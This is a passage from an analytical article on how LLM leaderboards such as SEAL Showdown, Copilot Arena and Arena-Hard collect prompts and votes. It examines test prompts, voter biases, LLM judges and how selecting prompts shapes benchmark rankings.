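Coding made up 12.4% of Showdown's prompts and reasoning 4.0%. Software and AI topics made up about 30% of Arena's prompts. Most of Showdown's other prompts were conversational: open questions, short factual questions, chitchat and requests to write something. Scale AI also had a language model rate the difficulty of Showdown's prompts from 1 to 5, and most scored 3 or lower, meaning someone with a college education could answer them.

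Scale takes this mix as a sign that the comparisons arise in natural conversation. However, its classifier has 14 categories, and none is for testing a model. The examples for short factual questions and chitchat, "What is the capital of France?" and "How are you doing today?", could both be tests. The reasoning example is a request to prove that the square root of 2 is rational, which is false, so a user who sent it would be either mistaken or trying to trick the model. As on compar:IA, the task labels therefore can't show how many prompts were tests.

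### Who votes on Showdown

About 60% of Showdown's voters took part in three or fewer comparisons, and people with fewer than 20 comparisons cast 95.3% of the votes. Scale AI concludes that the platform serves "casual users rather than a community of highly engaged enthusiasts".

The second figure shows that no small group dominates the ranking. But neither figure shows that the users are casual, because the app controls how often it offers a comparison. Someone could test models all day and be offered only three comparisons. Arena's early visitors, probably mostly hobbyists and researchers, also averaged fewer than three votes each.

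In *Introducing SEAL Showdown*, Gu (2025) criticises other leaderboards for relying on hobbyists and explains that Showdown's votes come from Playground, an app that Scale provides to contributors on its Outlier platform. By March 2026, Scale was collecting votes through an app called ChatLab. VentureBeat's *Scale AI launches Voice Showdown* reports that ChatLab had been available to more than 500,000 annotators, about 300,000 of whom had sent at least one prompt. Scale opened a waitlist for the general public only that month.

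Annotators label data and judge answers for AI developers, so comparing two chatbots is similar to their job. Showdown may have fewer hobbyists than Arena, but it has many more people who have evaluated models professionally. Some may write test prompts out of habit, while others may avoid them because they are tired of them from work.

Gu told Bloomberg's *Scale Unveils New AI Model Leaderboard System to Rival LMArena* (2025) that voting was voluntary and unpaid, and that contributors saw free access to expensive models as a perk. Arena attracts people with the same offer. Free access to many models in one app is useful for everyday tasks, but it also makes it easy to try the same question on several of them.

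The voters are highly educated, though somewhat less so than Scale AI suggests. The company, which took education data from résumés, says that 88.6% have a college degree, but its "college" category includes people who are still enrolled. It also says that more than half hold an advanced or professional degree, but someone in the "professional" category may have only a bachelor's degree and a job. The median age is 31, and the largest groups live in Asia (32.3%), North America (25.0%) and Europe (20.4%).

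Scale also has a commercial interest in evaluation. *Scale's SEAL Research Lab Launches Expert-Evaluated LLM Leaderboards* (2024) called the company a "third-party model evaluator trusted by leading AI labs". The company promises not to give outsiders the votes behind the ranking, and to wait 60 days before sharing similar data. This makes it harder for developers to train their models on current prompts, but prevents other researchers from reading the prompts to look for tests, as they can with much of Arena's data.

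### Extended thinking and the share of hard prompts

The mix of prompts can affect a ranking. Scale AI compared Claude models with and without extended thinking, a mode in which a model works through a problem at length before answering. The thinking versions did better on prompts with a difficulty of 4 or 5, but thinking made little difference on easier ones. The hard prompts were too rare to raise the thinking versions' overall scores.

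The adjustment for loading time complicates this result. Thinking makes answers take longer to load, and users tended to prefer slower answers. Scale suspects that people associate a longer wait with a more careful answer. But the slower answers may actually have been better, in which case adjusting for the wait removes some of the benefit of thinking.

Adjusting for loading time changes the ranking a lot. Without any adjustments, the thinking and non-thinking versions of Claude Opus 4.1 shared second place. Adjusting only for loading time moved the non-thinking version to fourth and the thinking version to seventh. But the thinking version had no lead over the other before the adjustment, so the shortage of hard prompts remains a reasonable explanation for why it didn't do better.

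### Showdown and Arena rankings in autumn 2025

Scale's Showdown ranking is dated September 20, 2025. The available Arena ranking closest in date, in LMArena's *Leaderboard Overview*, is from October 17. All 13 of Showdown's models have a close counterpart on Arena, which listed more than 150 models. The table shows eight of the 13.

| Model | Showdown, adjusted | Showdown, unadjusted | Arena text |
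|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Chat | 1 | 2 | 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 (thinking) | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3 | 5 | 39 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8 | 5 | 18 |
| o3 | 9 | 9 | 2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 12 | 13 | 86 |

The Showdown and Arena rankings differ most visibly in first place, mainly because of Scale's adjustments. Gemini 2.5 Pro led Showdown's unadjusted ranking, but it writes long answers, and adjusting for length alone moved it to fourth. Across all 13 models, the rank correlation with Arena is about 0.7 for the unadjusted ranking and 0.4 for the adjusted one. Neither version exactly matches Arena's method, because Arena has its own adjustment for length and formatting but doesn't adjust for loading time.

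The models also differed in ways not apparent from their names. Showdown used a June preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro, while Arena listed the later release. Scale found that OpenAI's o3 often omitted Markdown, the codes that produce headings and bold text, when it answered through the API. Adjusting for formatting alone moved o3 from ninth to fifth on Showdown.

Claude Sonnet 4 came third on Showdown but 39th on Arena, behind all but one of the other shared models. The adjustments don't explain its high position on Showdown, since they raised it only from fifth. The difference must come from something else, such as the prompts, the voters or the model's settings.

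Thinking also appears to help more on Arena. The thinking versions of Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 all ranked above the ordinary versions on Arena but below them in the adjusted Showdown ranking. This fits Scale's explanation, since about a third of Arena's prompts are hard by Arena's definition. But Scale defines difficulty differently, so the two shares are not directly comparable.

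Rankings on a single platform can also change. In Scale AI's March 2026 ranking, Gemini 2.5 Pro was third, GPT-5 Chat eighth and Claude Opus 4.1 twelfth, whereas Gemini had previously ranked below the other two. The listing no longer labelled Gemini as a preview, so the change may be partly due to a new version. A difference of a few places between Showdown and Arena is therefore weak evidence about how they collect votes.

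### Test prompts from the same pool of people

The gap between the two rankings was much larger for GPT-5. At its highest reasoning setting, it ranked second on Arena in October 2025. A follow-up post from November, Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown*, listed the same setting 21st out of 22, tied with DeepSeek-R1. GPT-5 did better on Showdown with less reasoning, ranking 19th at the medium setting and 14th at the low one.

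OpenAI had optimised GPT-5 for coding and agents, so Scale AI checked whether the shortage of coding prompts explained the model's low ranking. It ranked the models separately on coding and other prompts. At the medium setting, GPT-5 was 16th on coding and 14th on everything else, so more coding prompts of this kind would not have improved its ranking.

To test whether the in-use design was responsible, the company then told annotators to write prompts specifically to find differences between GPT-5 and other models, so these were evaluator-style prompts. GPT-5 still lost most of its decided comparisons against 11 of 12 opponents, winning 25% against Gemini 2.5 Flash and 31% against GPT-4.1. It won most of them only against o4-mini.

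This is the closest any of these platforms has come to changing the purpose of the prompts while keeping a similar group of voters. It is good evidence that GPT-5's low rank did not depend on collecting votes during ordinary conversations. The cause is more likely something the two settings shared, such as the annotators' taste in answers or the way Scale ran the model.

The experiment doesn't rule out an effect of purpose. Scale gives no win rates from ordinary use against the same opponents, so a shift of ten points could have gone unnoticed. Each win rate is based on only 55 to 84 comparisons, so its margin of error is about 10 to 13 points. Scale reports a total of 846 comparisons, but the numbers for individual opponents add up to 918. GPT-5 was also an unusual case, chosen because its rank was surprising.

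### Voice Showdown

In March 2026, Scale extended the design to spoken conversations. *Voice Showdown* (Gosai, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes two kinds of comparison, in which users speak and then either read two text answers or listen to two spoken ones. For spoken answers, they must hear at least three seconds of each before voting. The app offers a comparison on fewer than 5% of voice prompts.

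Scale doesn't offer comparisons on recordings shorter than five seconds, and it filters out greetings and replies such as "okay" and "thanks". A platform that collects votes during ordinary use can exclude such prompts before anyone votes on them, whereas Arena has to limit their effect afterwards. Even so, chitchat made up 40% of the voice prompts and open questions 33%, while each kind of technical task made up less than 3%.

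The prompts differ from Showdown's text prompts because people are less likely to dictate a program than to type one. The voting design can't explain the difference, since it is nearly the same in both cases.

More than half of the voice comparisons took place after the first exchange, which affects what people vote on. Users also explained what was wrong with the losing answer. According to VentureBeat, they blamed its content in 23% of cases at the first exchange and 43% from the eleventh onwards. Mishearing was a more common cause of failure early on, so a platform that mostly collects votes on opening prompts would give it much more weight. People who keep talking for eleven turns may also ask for different things, so the length of the conversation may not be the only cause of the change.

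Users might favour the model they had already chosen, and could recognise it by its voice. Gosai and colleagues therefore gave that model a new voice for each spoken comparison, and users showed almost no preference for it.

### Copilot Arena and votes in a code editor

Copilot Arena goes further than Showdown by making voting part of the user's work. It is an extension for Visual Studio Code, a popular code editor. Chatbot Arena announced it in November 2024, according to Willison. Chi, Chen and colleagues (2025) report in *Copilot Arena* that the extension collected 11,604 votes from 1,642 people in three months.

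When a programmer pauses, the extension sends the code around the cursor to two models and displays their suggested continuations one above the other. Pressing Tab accepts the top suggestion, and Shift+Tab accepts the bottom one. The programmer can also ignore both and keep typing. Accepting a suggestion inserts it into the file and counts as a vote. The extension then reveals the models' names.

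Programmers using Copilot Arena don't have to write a prompt, because the extension uses the code they already have. They also have a practical reason to choose well, since they have to fix any mistakes in the code they accept.

Copilot Arena's tasks differ from those in many coding tests. Only 18% involved algorithm design, the kind of self-contained problem common in programming contests. Others involved building the visible part of a website, writing server code or processing data. Many required the model to fill a gap between two existing pieces of code, a task found in only 2.6% of Chatbot Arena's coding prompts. Every Copilot Arena task included code, compared with 40% of coding prompts on Chatbot Arena.

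| | Median length | Length that 95% fall within |
|---|---|---|
| Copilot Arena | 1,600 characters | 18,000 characters |
| Chatbot Arena, coding | 1,400 characters | 7,800 characters |
| Chatbot Arena, all prompts | 700 characters | 2,900 characters |

The inputs Chi and colleagues collected are longer than Chatbot Arena's coding prompts, a difference they emphasise, but the gap is mainly among the longest inputs and the median is only slightly higher. The inputs are longer because the extension sends the contents of the file automatically, while a visitor to a website would have to paste them in.

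### Why Copilot Arena's ranking differs

Chi and colleagues compared Copilot Arena's ranking of ten models with other rankings. The rank correlation was 0.62 with Chatbot Arena's coding ranking, 0.48 with its general ranking, and 0.10 or lower with three coding benchmarks. They attribute the differences to Copilot Arena's more realistic data and tasks.

With so few models, these correlations are very uncertain. A correlation of 0.62 across ten models has a 95% interval from about 0 to 0.9, so the gap between 0.62 and 0.48 could easily be due to chance. Five of the ten models also had similar scores, so small random differences could change their order.

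Splitting the votes by task gives better support for the explanation. Chi and colleagues found that win rates changed by more than 16.6 percentage points between website and server work and algorithm design for 14 of the 45 pairs of models. Only 8 pairs changed that much between long and short files, and only 3 between Python and other languages.

Some of these changes must be due to chance. If the votes on algorithm design were spread evenly across pairs of models, each pair would have fewer than 50 votes, and its win rate would have a margin of error of about 14 points. But the comparison of long and short files also used small groups of votes and produced only 8 large changes, so chance alone probably doesn't explain all 14. The kind of task seems to affect which model programmers prefer.

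This supports the part of the explanation about tasks, but it doesn't show that voting during ordinary use caused the differences. Votes from website visitors who were asked to paste in unfinished server code might produce much the same ranking.

The editor also introduced a strong bias, as users accepted the top suggestion 86% of the time. The extension places the models at random, so neither gains an advantage on average, but the bias still makes votes a weaker signal of preference. Suppose users picked the top suggestion regardless of its content 72% of the time and chose by real preference the other 28%. The preference-based choices would split evenly between top and bottom, so the top would receive 72% + 14% = 86%. A model that users preferred 60% of the time would then win only 0.72 × 0.50 + 0.28 × 0.60 = 52.8% of the votes.

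The actual situation is probably less extreme. People took a median of six seconds to choose the top suggestion, which is too long for a reflex. The editor also had no button for a tie, so taking the first suggestion was sensible when the two were nearly the same. But the published scores are close together, as we would expect from this kind of dilution. Based on those scores, the best of the ten models would beat the worst only about 55% of the time.

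### Testing during ordinary use

People still test models when the vote is built into an everyday tool. One example file in Chi and colleagues' paper begins with a program that prints "Hello World" and asks for the user's name. Below it is a comment asking for code to run a DeepSeek model on a Windows computer. The opening looks like something a person types to see whether a new extension works, though the request may well be real. Another file implements a hash map, a standard data structure that most languages already provide, so it is probably a student's exercise.

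New users are especially likely to try things out. Chi and colleagues advertised Copilot Arena in online open-source communities, and anyone using another code completion tool had to turn it off first. People willing to do that for an experimental extension are probably more interested in comparing models than the average programmer. The researchers acknowledge that it is unclear whether their users represent all real-world use.

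An option to skip comparisons can further raise the share of votes that come from tests, since people in a hurry have a reason to skip. Suppose that 10% of the prompts in a chat app are tests, and that testers accept 60% of the comparisons it offers while people with work to do accept 20%. Out of 1,000 offers, 60 votes would come from tests (100 × 0.6) and 180 from organic requests (900 × 0.2), so tests would supply 25% of the votes. These acceptance rates are invented, and Scale hasn't published real ones.

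Copilot Arena's votes are even more selective. It served more than 4.5 million suggestions and received roughly one vote for every 390. Users were less likely to vote when suggestions took longer to appear. People probably typed past most suggestions and voted only when they stopped to look.

### Careless votes

People who came to Arena to compare models wanted to vote, but someone halfway through an email may vote just to get the second answer off the screen. If such votes are random, they shrink the gaps between models without changing their order, much as the preference for the top suggestion does in Copilot Arena. They do more damage if hurried people share a habit, such as choosing the answer that looks longer or better organised.

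VentureBeat presents Voice Showdown's design as a remedy for careless voting. After a vote, the app switches the user to the model they preferred, so a careless choice can leave them with a worse assistant. This argument is plausible for long conversations but weaker when a question needs only one answer or the user can switch back. The option to skip should also help, because impatient people can skip instead of voting carelessly. Neither Scale nor anyone else has tested whether in-use votes are more careful than Arena's, for example by adding comparisons in which one answer is clearly wrong.

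### Separating the design from the users and the product

Arena's own site now collects votes both in dedicated battles and during ordinary use. In March 2026 it began turning 10% of its direct chats, where visitors talk to one model, into battles between two randomly chosen models. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, these votes have counted towards the rankings since May 12. The prompts tend to be longer and harder than those in Arena's other battles, with more coding and more detailed instructions.

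One would expect the opposite from Showdown, whose in-use prompts are mostly easy and conversational. So interrupting people while they use a chatbot doesn't by itself produce everyday questions. Who uses Scale's app and what they use it for better explain the small share of coding on Showdown. Arena's change could also reflect its users, since people who choose direct chat may have different needs from those who choose a battle.

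*Inclusion Arena* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2025) shows even more clearly how much the product determines the prompts. It placed comparisons at random points in conversations inside two apps. One app, apparently Joyland, where people chat with fictional characters, supplied 493,094 of the 501,003 comparisons (98%). Although the users were not writing prompts to rank models, a ranking based on their votes mostly reflects role-play.

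Wang and colleagues also found that their votes fit a single ranking better than Chatbot Arena's do. If model A usually beat B and B usually beat C, then A was more likely to beat C as well. They connect this with more authentic use. A simpler explanation is that almost all their votes concerned one kind of conversation. Chatbot Arena's visitors ask for programs, poems and proofs, and a single ranking fits less well when a model can be good at one of these and poor at another.

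Some effects come from the voting design. Showdown users can't request ten battles in a row for the same riddle, which limits both repeated questions and the influence of frequent voters. Platforms that collect votes during ordinary use also get more votes in the middle of conversations. In Copilot Arena, the preference for the top suggestion comes from the layout and shortcuts. Arena found two similar biases in its converted chats, one towards the answer on the left and one towards models from the same company as the earlier answers, and now adjusts the scores for both.

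The most important possible effect of collecting votes during ordinary use, a smaller share of test prompts, is plausible but unproven. The operators of these platforms haven't asked people why they wrote their prompts, though they are well placed to find out because they control when the app offers a comparison. They could ask a random sample of users, including those who hadn't just voted, whether they needed the answer. They could also check whether people write more riddles after their first comparison, since the offer may give them the idea of testing the models.

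## Arena-Hard: a benchmark selected from arena prompts

Showdown and Copilot Arena collect votes from people who are busy with something else. Arena-Hard uses an LLM judge instead of human voters to compare models' answers to a few hundred prompts that researchers selected from arena conversations. Singh and colleagues note that developers widely use it to estimate how a model will do on Arena. The number of test prompts in Arena-Hard depends on the pool the prompts came from and the rule for selecting them.

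### The first version

In 2023, LMSYS released a million conversations from its chat site. In *LMSYS-Chat-1M*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) used those collected in Chatbot Arena to build Arena-Hard-200. They asked GPT-3.5-Turbo to score each prompt from 1 to 10 for how well it could test a model's problem-solving, creativity and truthfulness. The benchmark consists of 200 prompts that GPT-3.5-Turbo, Claude-2 and GPT-4 all scored 9 or higher.

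To check the scores, the researchers looked at users' votes between GPT-4 and the weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo. GPT-4 won 52% of the time on 50 high-scoring prompts and 22% on 50 low-scoring ones, so the high-scoring prompts showed the difference between the models more clearly.

The researchers therefore aimed to find good test material, whatever the prompt's writer had intended. One of their examples of a challenging prompt asks for a simple explanation of gravity for a 10-year-old. A parent might need that, but Tom's Guide set almost the same task as a test.

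### How the 2024 pipeline works

The best-known version is Arena-Hard-Auto, which has 500 prompts. Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024), in *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, describe how their selection pipeline, BenchBuilder, produced it:

1. Start with 200,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, and remove duplicates, conversations with more than one turn, and prompts in languages other than English.
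2. Turn each prompt into an embedding and group similar ones, which gives about 4,000 topic clusters.
3. Have GPT-4-Turbo check each prompt against seven criteria and give it one point for each criterion it meets.
4. Discard prompts that score below 6 and clusters whose average score is below 5. More than 500 clusters remain.
5. Choose 250 of those clusters at random and take two prompts from each.

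The first announcement, *From Live Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (Li, Chiang and colleagues, April 2024), gave a stricter rule for clusters, reporting that the 250 clusters had average scores of at least 6.

The next table lists the criteria and the share of 75,000 arena prompts that met each one, according to GPT-3.5-Turbo.

| Criterion | What the prompt does | Share of prompts |
|---|---|---|
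| Specificity | Asks for a well-defined output without ambiguity | 57.3% |
| Domain knowledge | Tests knowledge of a particular field | 63.4% |
| Complexity | Has several components or levels | 35.0% |
| Problem-solving | Requires working out a solution, not just recalling facts | 34.9% |
| Creativity | Requires a creative approach | 26.1% |
| Technical accuracy | Requires a precise and correct answer | 39.0% |
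| Real-world application | Relates to practical uses | 87.9% |

About 18% of the prompts scored 6 or higher, but only 0.2% met all seven criteria, so nearly every prompt that passes misses exactly one. This makes it hard for creative writing prompts to pass. A request for a bedtime story usually needs neither problem-solving nor technical accuracy, so it fails however creative it is. In a real example published by LMSYS, a request for the opening of a story about a man with an iPhone who lands in 1930s America scored 3.

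The labels are fairly consistent between language models. On 200 prompts, GPT-4-Turbo's labels matched the majority label from three other models 85.6% of the time. The paper reports no similar check against human labels.

LMSYS used the same seven criteria in May 2024 to create Arena's hard-prompts category. Llama-3-70B-Instruct labelled more than a million prompts, and about 20% scored 6 or higher. The category ranks models by users' votes, while Arena-Hard-Auto uses an LLM judge.

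### How selection changes the prompt distribution

Let p(x) be the share of prompt x in the pool, and let s(x) be the probability that the filter keeps it. If the researchers then sampled at random from what was left, the prompt's share of the benchmark would be

q(x) ∝ p(x) × s(x)

The symbol ∝ means "proportional to", so the products still have to be scaled to add up to 1.

The same formula works for groups of prompts. Suppose that 30% of the pool is tests, and that the filter keeps 25% of tests and 15% of organic requests. The tests it keeps are 0.30 × 0.25 = 7.5% of the pool, and the organic requests it keeps are 0.70 × 0.15 = 10.5%. The filter therefore keeps 18% of the pool, and tests make up about 42% of what it keeps.

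If it instead keeps 11% of tests and 21% of organic requests, it still keeps 18% overall (3.3% + 14.7%), but tests fall to 18% of the prompts kept. The two separate rates are invented, but the overall rate is close to the real one. Li and colleagues report only the overall rate, so we can't tell from their figures whether selection raised or lowered the share of tests.

Sampling by cluster changes the frequencies again. If a chosen cluster has n prompts that passed the filter, each has a 2 in n chance of selection. A prompt's share becomes

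q(x) ∝ p(x) × s(x) / P(c)

where P(c) is the sum of p × s over all the prompts in its cluster. Dividing by this sum removes the effect of the cluster's popularity. If 1,000 passing prompts are about database queries and 10 are about beekeeping, each topic gets two places, provided that both clusters are chosen. A beekeeping prompt is then 100 times as likely to be selected as a database prompt.

This limits any question that forms its own cluster to 0.4% of the benchmark, however many people send it. It can also overrepresent a rare topic, and it doesn't limit a broad subject such as software, which may span a hundred clusters with two prompts each.

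The filter is good at removing greetings. The greetings cluster had an average score of 2.7, and the prompt "Yo, what up my brother" met none of the criteria. The filter also removes simple test questions. One of LMSYS's examples, which scored 3, asks for ten sentences that end with the word "apple". It looks like a test of whether a model can follow an awkward rule.

Arena-Hard can only include prompts that people submitted to Chatbot Arena. Singh and colleagues note that the arena limited prompts to 12,000 characters, so nobody could paste in a long contract or report. The pipeline then discards conversations with more than one turn, which removes revealing follow-ups such as pasted error messages.

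### Scoring three prompts

The scores below are illustrative, not the output of GPT-4-Turbo. The first prompt is "How many r's are in strawberry?" The second is an invented coding challenge to write a Python function of under 40 lines that solves any sudoku without libraries, then state its worst-case running time. The third is a vague but real request: "My landlord won't return my deposit. What should I do?"

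| Criterion | Strawberry | Sudoku | Deposit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specificity | Yes | Yes | No |
| Domain knowledge | No | Yes | Yes |
| Complexity | No | Yes | No |
| Problem-solving | No | Yes | Yes |
| Creativity | No | No | No |
| Technical accuracy | Yes | Yes | No |
| Real-world application | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Score | 3 | 6 | 3 |

Labelling the strawberry and sudoku prompts as real-world is generous, but LMSYS's labeller gave that label even to the prompt about sentences ending in "apple". A generous labeller might also give the deposit question points for complexity and technical accuracy, since tenancy law is complicated and a wrong answer could cost money. The question would still score only 5, because it is neither specific nor creative.

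The filter therefore removes the famous test question that anyone can check but keeps the elaborate one that somebody made up for the occasion.

### Does specificity favour tests?

There is some reason to think the selection favours tests over real requests. A tester needs to know what counts as a good answer, and a prompt with an exact output makes that easier. Someone with a problem may not know what to ask for, and partly wants the chatbot's help working that out. GPT-4-Turbo was also instructed to judge how well each prompt "can assess the capabilities of advanced AI assistants", and the criterion for domain knowledge is whether the prompt tests the model.

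Some of the published examples look like tests. Only one of LMSYS's ten examples meets all seven criteria. It asks for a Python script in which each pair of lines rhymes when read aloud, which anyone is unlikely to need for work. A physics problem in the paper, about an accelerating 50,000 kg aeroplane, meets six criteria and reads like an exam question, although a pupil could have sent it as homework.

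But real requests can be very specific too. Another of LMSYS's examples comes from someone setting up an email server at home. They explain that their internet provider won't supply a fixed address and that a mobile connection with one costs too much for general use, so they want to send only the email traffic over it. They have already tried several guides. The prompt scores 6, and it is probably a real request, because someone who only wanted to compare two chatbots would have little reason to invent so much detail.

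Specificity probably favours people who can describe a technical problem well, whether or not they are testing. The person with the deposit problem could also pass by giving the country, the lease terms and the landlord's reasons. It is unclear whether the filter keeps a larger share of tests than of organic requests. The 500 prompts are public, so researchers could label those with strong signs of either purpose and compare them with a random sample from the pool.

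### Replacing the voter with a judge

In Arena-Hard-Auto, every model answers the same 500 prompts. The judge, GPT-4-Turbo by default, compares each answer with one from an older model, GPT-4-0314. The judge first writes its own answer, then chooses one of five verdicts, from "significantly better" to "significantly worse". It judges each pair twice, swapping the order of the two answers the second time, which gives 1,000 judgments per model. The researchers fit Bradley-Terry scores to the results and convert them into win rates against GPT-4-0314.

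The judge model has no information about why a user wrote a prompt. This mattered when Li and colleagues compared GPT-4-Turbo with Claude 3 Opus as judges. On some coding questions, Claude 3 Opus preferred a simple answer that would teach the user more, while GPT-4-Turbo preferred a more practical one. They suspect that GPT-4-Turbo's choice is closer to what the average user wants, though it may not be what the person who sent the question wanted.

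The choice of judge also affects the scores. With Claude 3 Opus as judge, Claude 3 Sonnet's win rate rose from 46.8% to 63.6%, while that of GPT-4-0613 fell from 37.9% to 30.6%. Using GPT-4-Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro together as judges reduced the bias towards a judge's own family of models. Arena reported in September 2026 that LLM judges still prefer their own responses 70% more often than humans do.

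Judges can also favor longer answers. When the researchers told Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct to answer in as much detail as possible, its score rose from 44.5 to 53.5. When they adjusted the scores for length and formatting, the same instruction lowered its score from 41.7 to 39.8.

### What the validation measures

Li and colleagues use two main measures to validate the benchmark. Separability is the share of model pairs whose confidence intervals do not overlap. Agreement is the average score across model pairs when the benchmark's ranking is compared with Chatbot Arena's. A pair scores +1 if the same model is confidently ahead in both rankings, −1 if the rankings confidently disagree, and 0 if the benchmark can't separate the two models.

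This average must leave out pairs that Arena can't separate, as the April announcement says it does. The paper describes it as covering every pair, but Arena separated only 85.8% of them, so agreement over all pairs could not have reached the reported 90.9%.

| | Arena-Hard-Auto | AlpacaEval 2.0 | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts per model | 500 | 800 | 160 |
| Separability | 87.4% | 83.2% | 22.6% |
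| Agreement with Chatbot Arena | 90.9% | 82.5% | 26.6% |

These results cover 20 models. AlpacaEval and MT-Bench are other benchmarks that use LLM judges, and the AlpacaEval figures include its adjustment for length. Arena-Hard-Auto separated slightly more pairs than Arena with more than 10,000 votes per model, and it costs only about $20 per model.

A benchmark can have high separability without being representative. A set of 500 chess problems might separate models very well without measuring how well they write letters. The confidence intervals reflect random variation in the judgments, but not the risk that the prompts are wrong for a particular use.

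Agreement with Arena has a similar limit, because if Arena's mix of prompts differs from ordinary use, a benchmark can agree with Arena perfectly and differ in the same way. The April announcement treats Chatbot Arena as "ground truth", which is reasonable for a benchmark meant to be a cheap substitute for it.

Agreement was highest, at 98.6%, when Li and colleagues used Arena's English hard-prompts ranking as the reference. For that comparison, the same seven criteria had selected both the benchmark's prompts and the votes. The result is good evidence that an LLM judge can reproduce people's ranking on such prompts, but it doesn't show whether the prompts are typical of requests more broadly.

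### The same filter on ordinary conversations

Li and colleagues ran the pipeline on 150,000 queries from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with OpenAI's chatbots. This is a useful control because the site that collected them had no battles. They found 185 good clusters and took two prompts from each of the best 125 to make a set called Wild-Hard-Auto, which they compared with 250 random WildChat prompts.

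| | Wild-Hard-Auto | Random WildChat prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Separability | 86.7% | 75.6% |
| Agreement with Chatbot Arena | 88.6% | 36.4% |
| Rank correlation with Chatbot Arena | 0.915 | 0.455 |

The filtered prompts in Wild-Hard-Auto did almost as well as Arena-Hard-Auto, so the pipeline doesn't need prompts written by people who came to compare models. Wild-Hard-Auto could still contain many test prompts, since people also test ordinary chatbots and the filter might select those prompts.

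All the percentages fit a test of ten models, which form 45 pairs, of which Arena could separate 44. If so, Wild-Hard-Auto separated 39 pairs, all in the same order as Arena, while the random prompts separated 34, with 25 in the same order as Arena and 9 in the opposite order.

On about a fifth of the pairs, they confidently ranked the two models in the opposite order to Arena. Li and colleagues also tested two random samples of arena prompts on ten models. By the same calculation, each sample contradicted Arena on at most three pairs.

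Ordinary requests may favour different models than arena prompts do, which could explain the 36.4%. If so, the figure would be a reason to doubt that Arena's ranking applies to ordinary use, although the paper treats it as a weakness of random prompts.

Another explanation is that the LLM judge did badly on the random sample. WildChat contains toxic conversations and prompts that make no sense, and a judge might reward a model for refusing or for writing a long reply to a meaningless prompt. The two experiments may also have used different sets of ten models. A better test would have people vote on the answers to the random prompts. If their votes also contradicted Arena on the same pairs of models, the judge's errors would not explain the disagreement.

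WildChat has selection effects of its own. Its organisers offered free use of the chatbots in return for permission to publish the conversations. Arena makes much the same offer, so the two projects probably attracted similar people. People who use a research project's chatbot are also likely to be more technical than the average ChatGPT user. WildChat's main advantage as a control is that its users saw only one answer and did not vote.

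### WildBench and the task mix

Lin, Deng and colleagues (2024) report in *WildBench*, which describes a benchmark designed to keep WildChat's mix of tasks, that coding and debugging account for more than 57% of Arena-Hard. About 30% of the arena votes from 2025 were on software or AI topics. The figures come from different periods and labellers, but the gap is large enough to suggest that selection raised the share of programming. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their criteria may favour technical subjects.

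WildBench has 1,024 tasks. To build it, Lin and colleagues removed very short and very long queries, near-duplicates and toxic conversations, and kept only the last conversation from each device. Three language models then rated the difficulty of each task, and the researchers dropped those that all three rated easy. They sampled the remaining tasks to roughly match WildChat's mix of task categories, and human reviewers removed nonsensical tasks.

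The resulting benchmark is more balanced than Arena-Hard, and its queries are longer, averaging 979 characters compared with 406. The new benchmark also includes up to four earlier turns of a conversation, which Arena-Hard leaves out.

WildBench corrects the mix of subjects but not of difficulty. It deliberately excludes easy requests, such as asking ChatGPT for the capital of Australia, even though they are ordinary. Its task categories also don't distinguish tests from organic requests. One printed example asks for a "beautiful and poetic" essay of more than 1,200 words on the economic effects of the G20 summit, with references to ancient Indian history. This could be strange homework or a test with several rules to check.

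Lin and colleagues also validate their benchmark, WildBench, against Chatbot Arena. Among top-ranking models, the correlation with Arena's ratings was 0.98 for WildBench's pairwise measure and 0.91 for Arena-Hard. WildBench uses a different pool of prompts and a more balanced mix of tasks, yet it puts the leading models in much the same order. This makes it harder to argue that Arena-Hard's heavy share of programming badly distorts its ranking.

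Wild-Hard-Auto, a set of hard prompts from WildChat, ranks models much as hard prompts from Arena do, while random WildChat prompts do not. In these experiments, using hard rather than typical prompts seems to affect the rankings more than which pool the prompts come from.

### The case for hard prompts

Easy prompts often can't show which model is better. If both models answer a question about cake perfectly well, the verdict depends on style or chance. Li and colleagues tested this by comparing pairs of models, such as GPT-4 and Llama-2-70b-chat, on 50 prompts at each score from 0 to 7. The stronger model's lead grew with the prompt score, so a benchmark of high-scoring prompts needs fewer comparisons to tell models apart.

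They also have in mind a developer who has several versions of a model, wants to know which is best before releasing one, and can't wait for thousands of votes. The April announcement describes benchmarks as tools for choosing between models, not for certifying how well they perform. Having experts write hard questions is expensive. According to the paper, GPQA, a benchmark of 500 science questions, cost more than $120,000 to create, whereas scoring 200,000 arena prompts cost about $500.

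This is a good argument for using hard prompts to detect differences in ability, but a weaker one for using them to choose a chatbot for everyday work. LMSYS found that Llama-3-8B-Instruct was about level with GPT-4-0314 on Arena's English leaderboard but dropped sharply in the ranking for hard English prompts. On Arena-Hard-Auto, its win rate against GPT-4-0314 was only 20.6%.

A programmer would be right to care about that gap. Someone who mostly wants recipes and polite emails might be just as happy with the smaller model, which is cheaper to run. They also can't work out from the 20.6% how often they would notice a difference, because the filter removed most prompts like theirs.

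A model's advantage on hard prompts may eventually matter to everyone, as people bring harder problems to better chatbots. Lin and colleagues similarly observe that longer context limits led WildChat users to submit longer queries. Such a shift would be a reason to include hard prompts, but not to leave out all others.

### Training on arena data

Singh and colleagues used Arena-Hard to test whether arena data gives developers an advantage. They trained three copies of a 7-billion-parameter Cohere model, changing only the share of training examples that came from arena battles. The other examples covered instruction-following, mathematics, code and several languages. Each copy then answered the 500 Arena-Hard prompts, and GPT-4o judged its answers against those of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

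| Arena share of training data | Win rate on Arena-Hard | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, although the researchers did not tune the training for the best result. Most of the gain came from the first 30%. Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, fell slightly. Singh and colleagues conclude that the gains do not carry over beyond Arena.

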